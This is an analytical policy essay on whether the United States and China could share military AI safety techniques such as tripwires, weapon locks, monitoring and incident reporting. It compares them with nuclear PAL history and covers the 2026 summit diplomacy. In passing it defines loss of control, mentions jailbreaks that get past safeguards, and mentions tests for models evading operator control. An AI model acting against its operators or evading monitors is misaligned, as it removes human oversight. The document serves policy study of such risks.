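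Loss of control means a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. It differs from unauthorized use because no person has given a wrong order.

Finally, somebody could steal a model. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing from the inventory.

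A PAL guards only against unauthorized use, including use by thieves. Unintended engagement, automated escalation and loss of control can all happen after an authorized person has entered the correct code.

### Ideas and procedures

The easiest AI safety techniques to share resemble what American officials told the Soviet Union about nuclear weapons safety in the early 1960s. An official can explain them in a conversation, and the other side can carry them out without help.

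The simplest technique to share is a rule that only a human may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the United States to state this rule publicly and press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commissioners thought they could still help, because a state that believes its rivals have not automated their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. Sharing the rule tells a rival almost nothing. The commissioners admitted that some leaders may resist it because they trust a machine more than their own officers. Coded locks might ease that concern by giving these leaders another way to keep officers from acting alone.

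A tripwire is a point at which an automated system must stop and wait for a human before it escalates. Arms control experts proposed tripwires to the commission, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, and the final report adopted the idea. Like the coded lock, a tripwire is easy to describe without revealing any design. Its exact position is sensitive, because an enemy who knew what made a system pause could make it pause at a bad moment. Two governments could tell each other that they use tripwires without saying where.

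Outside nuclear command, tripwires have a military drawback. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* points out that most militaries want the speed that automation gives them. A rival might therefore accept tripwires in principle but set them so high that they are rarely triggered.

Shared test standards may be easier to win support for. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thinks norms for testing autonomous weapons before deployment are ambitious but possible, since no military wants a weapon that attacks its own side. But a weapon that passes better tests is also likely to perform better in combat, and a detailed American test plan would reveal which failures the Pentagon worries about. The donor could reveal less by describing the kinds of tests it runs but withholding the results.

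China might even be able to help the United States with incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it, and RAND suggested that the United States could learn from that experience. A report on a weapons incident might describe the type of fault and its consequences but leave out the model and the mission. A rival would still learn something about what goes wrong in the other side's forces.

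### Locks on weapons and models

The commission's example, a way to keep unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon, most closely resembles the PAL. Requiring a cryptographic code to arm a drone does not make the drone more accurate. This kind of cryptography is well known, so a donor could recommend it without revealing a weapon's design, and the recipient's engineers could build it.

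Protecting a model's weights from theft is similar but harder. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest joint standards for securing weights, including special hardware to guard them and ways for outsiders to confirm the protection without seeing the weights. They cite international cryptography standards, which let countries agree on a method while each builds its own version. Discussing weight security with a rival could, however, expose gaps in the donor's defences.

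Helping a rival protect its models would also make the donor's own spying harder. Good protection would stop a terrorist group from stealing a Chinese military model, but it would also stop an American intelligence agency from doing so. This conflict was milder for warheads, because the United States was not trying to steal Russian ones.

### Methods built into the model

Methods for changing a model's behavior or examining its internals are integrated measures, like the later PALs. They could reduce unintended engagements and loss of control, but they do poorly on the commission's test.

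Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of a safety technique that could also make a rival's weapons more effective. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn high ratings. RAND notes that the method works for any set of values, so it could make a model support freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology. In a weapon, it could make the control system follow the commander's intentions more closely, which would prevent some accidents but also make the weapon more useful in an attack.

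Monitoring means having a person or a second program watch a model for signs of misbehaviour. It does not make the model more capable, but a commander who trusts the monitor may give the model more freedom. The donor's main risk is revealing what its own monitors miss. Sandia and its Russian partner faced the same problem with their warhead sensors, and did not share the software code or the known limitations.

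Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, mostly to improve safety. Engineers who understand why a model acts as it does may be able to find faults before deployment. But according to RAND, discoveries in the field have in a few cases led to new designs that run more efficiently. These designs are no safer, and they would especially help Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips because of American export controls.

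The table applies the commission's test to each technique. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these effects in weapons.

| Technique | Safety gain for the rival | Military gain for the rival | What the giver reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human authorization of nuclear use | No launch by a machine alone | None | Almost nothing |
| Tripwires | Time for people to stop an escalation | None, and some loss of speed | Little, if it keeps their positions secret |
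| Incident reports | Earlier warning of faults | Small | Some of its own failures |
| Test standards | Fewer untested weapons in use | Moderate: more dependable weapons | Which failures it looks for |
| Codes that lock a weapon | Less unauthorized use | Small | Little, if the rival builds the lock |
| Protection of weights | Fewer stolen models | Small | Possibly gaps in its own defences |
| Monitoring | More chances to catch misbehaviour | Moderate: more freedom for the model | What its monitors miss |
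| Training for reliability | Fewer unintended actions | Large | Training methods |
| Interpretability | Better understanding of faults | Uncertain, possibly large | Research insights |

### Four research areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research in which rivals might cooperate, without focusing on weapons. They group the risks into three kinds: cooperation may advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. They divide the first kind in two, because improving everyone's AI is different from helping a rival catch up.

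The first, verification, means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power went into training a model. It mostly confirms what the owner has said, so it is unlikely to make anyone's models better. However, an inspector in a data centre may see its hardware and security systems, and a partner who helps design the checks could plant a flaw that later lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

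Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are good candidates for sharing because they record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often try to shape international standards to suit themselves.

Sharing infrastructure, such as computing clusters, is riskier because computers that run safety experiments can also train military models, and a partner could tamper with them. In the 1990s, American officials blocked the sale of high-speed computers to Russia's weapons institutes for a similar reason. Bucknall and colleagues add, however, that a rival's progress would be easier to notice on a shared machine, which makes a secret advantage less likely.

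Evaluations test what a model can do, and they are riskiest to share when the ability being tested is dangerous. To find a model's upper limit, testers use techniques that bring out its best performance, and these can also make it more capable in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in their models' standard settings. Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks may also require secret information about those networks. Tests for false or biased statements are much less risky to share.

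Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rule out the latter two. They did not assess the benefits, which matter here because verification is most useful when a government has promised something that others want to check, and there are fewer such promises without arms limits. Some Sandia engineers thought that a turn towards verification had ruined the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. Protocols are therefore a better fit for safety assistance than verification.

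RAND reaches a similar conclusion about China. Its proposals include comparing the two countries' risk-management frameworks, defining "red lines" at which a model's dangerous abilities call for more concern, and exchanging lessons about running a government safety institute. It argues that even modest contact would let specialists get to know each other in case their governments later want to do more.

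RAND also considers the objection that China's researchers will soon discover the same safety methods anyway. It replies that even a few months' lead could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a fair point about military competition, but if the method would prevent an accident that could spread beyond China, withholding it also leaves the United States less safe during those months.

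At a meeting summarised in GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), American and Chinese experts thought cooperation was most likely on issues that were mainly technical or related to preventing incidents. But they were discussing AI and nuclear energy, where a better safety method does not improve a weapon.

### Where the comparison with nuclear locks fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

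The AI proposals also tend to exaggerate the precedent. NSCAI wrote that the United States shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared "basic designs" in the early 1960s, and RAND also refers to shared technology. The evidence from 1961 to 1963 shows officials explaining the idea of a lock and some of the practice around it. The Soviet case is therefore a precedent for telling a rival about tripwires or authorization rules, but not for handing over a working safety system.

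The biggest difference is that making an AI weapon more reliable also makes it more effective in battle. A PAL adds no explosive power to a warhead. But if better target recognition halves the mistakes of an autonomous weapon, the weapon hits fewer civilians and more of its intended targets, and both give its owner a reason to use it more. If the owner triples the number of missions, the total number of mistakes rises by half. The nuclear version of this problem arose only because locks made leaders more comfortable.

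Another difference is that an autonomous weapon keeps making decisions after release, when most of the feared accidents would happen. A warhead makes no further decisions once an authorized person enters the code, so the PAL isn't needed after that point. The environmental sensing device might be a closer model because it keeps checking conditions after launch. But it relies on engineers specifying those conditions in advance, and nobody can list everything that might confuse a weapon looking for a tank.

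PALs also worked, at least once engineers had moved them deep inside the weapon. Methods for overseeing AI are less dependable. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even models trained with human feedback could still be "jailbroken" with prompts that get around their safeguards. They added that current safety methods offer limited guarantees and may not carry over to models that act more independently or to new kinds of failure. A monitoring method shared in good faith could fail on the recipient's next model. If the recipient still trusted it, sharing it might do more harm than good.

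The donor's own military may not have much to teach either. NSCAI was confident in the Pentagon's procedures for testing autonomous weapons and saw little evidence that Russia or China had anything as rigorous. But *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lowered risk thresholds are weakening long-established safety engineering principles, and that those principles would rule out many AI systems for military use. If the paper is right, the United States would do better to fix its own practice before sharing it with a rival.

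Private firms own much of the knowledge about AI safety techniques. The American PALs came from Sandia, a government laboratory, so the president could decide what to share. To share a company's training methods, a government would need the company's consent or a legal way to compel it, and the company would want to protect its commercial secrets.

But many leading AI developers have already published the frameworks they use to manage dangerous capabilities. Chinese officials can read them, just as Soviet diplomats could read the *Saturday Evening Post*. American and Chinese scientists also write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Ding thinks complex technologies require this kind of contact between specialists, and AI has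 much more of it than nuclear weapons did. However, the contact is mostly between academics, not between the engineers who build weapons.

### The kill switch again

A rival would have at least as much reason to distrust an American AI component as Pakistan had to distrust American locks. Engineers can check a lock's circuits against a drawing, but they cannot inspect a large model as thoroughly for behaviour that only a secret signal would trigger.

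In 2026 the US government made a related argument about an American supplier, the AI company Anthropic, saying that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

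Whichever court was right, the Pentagon was unwilling to depend on a model that an American company could influence, so the Chinese or Russian military is unlikely to accept one open to influence by an American company or agency. This rules out most finished products, including trained models and monitoring systems that run on the donor's computers. A written method is easier to accept because the recipient's engineers can build the system themselves, as the Russian institutes did with their warhead sensors.

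### Sharing in a technology race

Stafford and Trager built a formal model of when the leader in an AI race would share knowledge with a rival. Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, and one is ahead. In each period, a state can give up 1 unit of payoff to do research, which produces a discovery with probability ν and causes a failure with probability φ. A failure reduces both states' payoffs by λ. Each discovery is worth α per period, which the two states split if they both have it. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI". The state that makes it first gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.

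The leader can offer to hand over an older, already tested discovery each time it makes a new one, if the laggard does no research in return. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gains knowledge without doing the research, and the leader is sure of winning. Because only one state does research, each side's expected loss from failures falls from 2φλ to φλ per period.

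When ordinary discoveries are modestly valuable, the states can avoid a race if the laggard is far enough behind. When discoveries are worth more and the stakes of winning are high, they can avoid one only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader no longer worries enough to share. When they lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has less to fear from a race.

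Sharing knowledge can also succeed where paying the laggard to stay out of the race would fail. Under a cash deal, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. With shared knowledge, the gap stays the same, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. Some deals survive even if one side cannot see whether the other is cheating.

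This is a bargain for restraint, so it is closer to an arms limit than to safety assistance. Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nonproliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear energy. Their model does not include spending on safety. In it, a leader would gain nothing by giving discoveries to a laggard that kept on racing, because the leader would have to split the value of each discovery and the laggard would be closer to winning.

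A PAL for AI would be something else, a technique that lowers φ without adding to the rival's stock of knowledge. That sounds harmless, but a small calculation from the same set-up shows how it could backfire. Consider a laggard so far behind that it has no real chance of winning. A discovery would still bring it α/2 in every later period. With a discount factor δ, which makes later benefits count for less, research is worth its cost only if

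ν × (α/2) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 + φλ.

Let ν = 0.4, δ = 0.95 and α = 0.3. The left side is then 1.14. If the expected cost of failures, φλ, is 0.25, the right side is 1.25 and the laggard stays out. If the leader then shares a technique that halves the chance of failure, the right side falls to 1.125 and the laggard starts doing research. The leader used to bear no risk from the laggard's failures, and now expects to lose 0.125 per period. If the laggard had already been racing, sharing the technique would have saved the leader 0.125 per period.

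According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that share the risk of a disaster and found that a low risk sustains perpetual racing while a high risk rules it out. A safety technique that lowers the risk could therefore remove a reason to slow down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its dangers. According to Hatz's summary, investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

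The effect of narrowing the gap between rivals is less clear. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that narrow the gap between competitors lead them to cut back on safety. This counts against sharing techniques like human feedback, which could help a laggard catch up. But in the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, so helping them catch up might have made them more careful.

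Neither result settles what China or Russia would do, because the participants in that game were not governments and the model assumes a particular trade-off between safety and performance. The disagreement matters less for tripwires and weapon locks, which hardly change how far behind a rival is.

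## Have the United States and China begun to help each other avoid military AI accidents?

The United States and China have not yet begun to help each other avoid military AI accidents, judging by what they have published. Neither government has reported giving the other a technique, test or tool. Since November 2024 they have promised to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, begun official talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing AI models.

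### From nuclear weapons to "super intelligence"

The two countries' first step was mainly about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House readout quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called for a similar statement in 2021. According to the same readout, Biden and Xi also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. None of this was binding, and the use of nuclear weapons was the only decision they said humans must control.

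When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to a research centre at Tsinghua University (CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

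The talks began in September, before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

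At the end of the visit, each government published its own account of the agreements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages on AI side by side, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", which allows for an earlier meeting, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised it "in November 2026" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

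The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials kept writing "AI". The difference is mostly harmless because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. However, it could cause confusion about which incidents to report through the channel. Most researchers use the term for a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude a drone that misreads a radar signal. An American official might not think such a fault worth reporting, while a Chinese official would.

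Chinese officials also put more emphasis on deliberate misuse. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). This pledge seems aimed at criminals and terrorists at least as much as at faulty weapons.

The September agreement with the clearest military content concerned crisis communication and prevention, not AI. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on the subject "as soon as possible". The Chinese foreign ministry listed this separately from the AI dialogue, and neither the ministry nor ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes any link between the two. If an autonomous Chinese vessel rammed an American ship, it would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and the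 published texts do not specify which channel the two sides would use.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

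In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This version would let a general order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, because it requires a human only at the launch. A rule that humans must take part in any military decision would stop even a ship's defences from firing at an incoming missile on their own.

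It is also unclear what a human has to do to be "involved". Suppose a targeting program proposes 100 strikes an hour and one officer approves each of them. The officer has 36 seconds per strike, which is enough to press a button but probably not to notice a mistake. A force that worked this way could truthfully say it was keeping the promise.

The Chinese account is much less detailed. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presented this as Xi's own remark, not as an agreement between the leaders, and did not mention military decisions. The Chinese readout in September had included almost the same words. Someone who read only the Chinese texts would not learn that the leaders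 had agreed to anything new about military AI in Shenzhen.

Xi may well have accepted what Bessent described. He had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons, and in 2021 his government published a position paper warning that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But the only detailed account comes from Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who does not oversee the military. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

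The financial news site BigGo Finance went further and reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). That phrase is not in the Chinese readout or in Bessent's account, so it deserves little weight. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

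### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether they have. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange had still not happened a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

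Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they were both very interested in superintelligence but had not discussed a definition. Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate meeting of officials. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or their officials may have met without announcing it.

A meeting between officials would not by itself show that they exchanged anything technical. Bessent was describing what he hoped would happen, and AsiaOne's account of his later interview, after Shenzhen, does not mention testing methods.

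### Promises, channels and assistance

So far, the United States and China have mostly set up ways to communicate and promised to restrain their own conduct. Safety assistance would require one of them to give the other something that makes the recipient's systems safer.

| Date | Step | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration of restraint |
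| May 2026 | Agreement to start an official AI dialogue | Way to communicate |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue set up; incident channel agreed | Way to communicate |
| September 2026 | Planned memorandum between the armed forces | Way to communicate, not specific to AI |
| November 2026 | Expected exchange of testing methods | Safety assistance, if it happens |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Declaration of restraint |

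The incident channel could become a form of assistance if the two countries used it to explain malfunctions as well as report them. If China warned the United States that a Chinese military system had malfunctioned, American commanders would be less likely to mistake the malfunction for an attack. A warning alone would be communication, like the notifications that Washington and Moscow promised each other in 1971. If Chinese engineers also explained the cause, American engineers could look for the same fault in their own systems.

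The 1971 agreement was more specific, naming events that required notification, such as unidentified objects on a warning system. The United States and China have not published such a list, and EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent spoke of warnings about serious incidents involving a country's models, which may or may not include weapons. Both governments would have reason to leave weapons out, since reporting a military fault shows a rival where to look for a weakness.

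An exchange about human judgment would come closer than anything else on the American agenda to what John McNaughton did in the early 1960s, when he told Soviet officials about weapon locks. An American officer could explain who has to approve a strike, and what the system does if nobody answers, without describing any software. The promise made in Shenzhen commits each side to keeping a human involved but gives neither side any help in doing it well.

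### Confidence without limits

Lonergan, writing two weeks before Shenzhen, thinks the talks are best understood as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals' conduct clearer to each other without limiting their forces. She says the talks are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification.

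Her interpretation still holds after Shenzhen. The new promise covers how the two armed forces use AI, which brings it slightly closer to an arms limit, but neither side can check whether the other keeps it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to confirm that an officer really decides each strike, they would have to watch the officer at work, probably during a war.

The promise could still make each side less inclined to automate, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence hoped for nuclear launch decisions. Lonergan notes that both governments worry about AI playing a part in those decisions. But a Chinese planner would need some reason to believe that American commanders will wait for a human to decide, and so far the two governments have published little beyond the promise.

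### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes a more practical proposal, called "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements are probably not achievable for now. Each country would instead reduce the risks of its own systems for the sake of its own security, and share some of what it learns. He would start with ways of testing models for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control.

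Sheehan's proposal is very close to the nuclear model of helping a rival without asking for limits. He also thinks each country could help the other. Technical research on the safety of advanced models is more established in the United States, while China has more experience regulating AI, including registering and testing models. The proposal covers advanced models in general, not weapons specifically, so military engineers would have to adapt it.

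He accepts that testing for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is that if a method makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The rule is sensible unless risk compensation cancels the gain. If "25 percent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents per use, the gain disappears once the owner uses the model a third more often (0.75 × 4/3 = 1).

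Sheehan thinks the Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but that a long conversation often makes it clear whether the other side has really worked on the problem. This seems right for specialists, because an engineer who has tested a system for a certain fault can usually answer detailed questions about it. It is less convincing for the officials who have led the talks so far, since a well-briefed trade negotiator could sound serious about a risk that nobody in the Chinese armed forces was testing for.

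### Two kinds of doubt

Some critics think these efforts miss the main danger. Salib argued in October 2026 that only a deal on the pace of AI development would matter. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the two governments' dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, so by that standard they have achieved nothing.

How convincing this is depends on the kind of accident. If the danger is that models become more powerful faster than anyone learns to control them, exchanging tests helps only while the tests keep up. Sheehan himself writes that the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. But two armed forces could also clash by accident using the systems they have today. Slower development would not prevent that, though a clear alert or a rule about human approval might. The nuclear precedent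 also somewhat weakens Salib's argument, because a coded lock reduces the risk of an unauthorized launch however many warheads its owner builds.

Wong and Fedasiuk objected in May 2026 that the talks serve Beijing's interests. They could be right, because Chinese researchers came later to technical AI safety and so may have more to learn, and because Beijing could offer cooperation on safety in return for access to American chips.

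The events of November don't show China getting that access. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit. It was also American officials who proposed the incident mechanism in September.

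Some Chinese commentators suspect the opposite, that the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). Both groups could be partly right, since each government may want the talks for selfish reasons and still benefit from fewer accidents.

### Who would do the exchanging?

In June 2026 the Asia Society, a non-profit based in New York, asked which agencies would handle a technical exchange. So far the role has gone to economic agencies. Bessent has been the main American official speaking about the dialogue, and China's commerce ministry says it will handle follow-up to the September consultations through the same trade mechanism.

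Bessent and He Lifeng already meet regularly, so officials working on tariffs can add AI to the agenda without creating a new institution. But neither the US Treasury nor the Chinese commerce ministry builds or tests weapons. When American and Russian laboratories worked together on warhead security in the 1990s, the energy and defence departments of both countries ran the steering committee, so the departments that approved each topic also employed the experts on it.

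The trade setting also invites the bargaining that Sheehan warned against. He wrote in July that China must not be able to use the dialogue to offer more work on safety in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that adopts safety measures as a favour will do it half-heartedly. If that was all Chinese officials wanted, he thought the Americans should walk away. Two months later the two governments held their first AI dialogue inside their trade consultations. They may be keeping the two subjects separate, but the same officials are responsible for both, and a dispute over tariffs could easily delay the AI talks.

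In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Regular meetings of working-level officials would help build that habit. Leaders' summits are less reliable because they depend on the relationship between two men, who have many other issues to settle. When Trump and Xi meet again in Miami in mid-December, they will probably have to deal with tariff cuts and the fate of their trade truce.

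Accusations of technology theft are another obstacle. Protecting intellectual property was due to be near the top of the September agenda, alongside the risks of advanced models. In November Washington was dealing with a spying case connected to the American chipmaker Nvidia, though Bessent said it did not come up in Shenzhen. He called some Chinese models "dangerous" because they were being used in cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An official who proposed giving China a testing method would have to show that it could not help Chinese developers catch up. After the 1999 Cox report, American officials would not even sign a letter calling the earlier nuclear exchanges mutually beneficial.

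The engineers who build and test military AI in the two countries have not worked together for long, and none of the agreements published in 2026 sets up contact between them. The planned military memorandum covers crisis communication, and Sheehan expects nongovernmental meetings to deal with less sensitive subjects. If Ding is right about nuclear locks, the engineers' lack of shared experience hardly matters for a simple rule about human approval, but it would matter a great deal for a method of monitoring a weapon's software. The American engineers who could explain how such a method fails have not met their Chinese counterparts through any officially announced channel.
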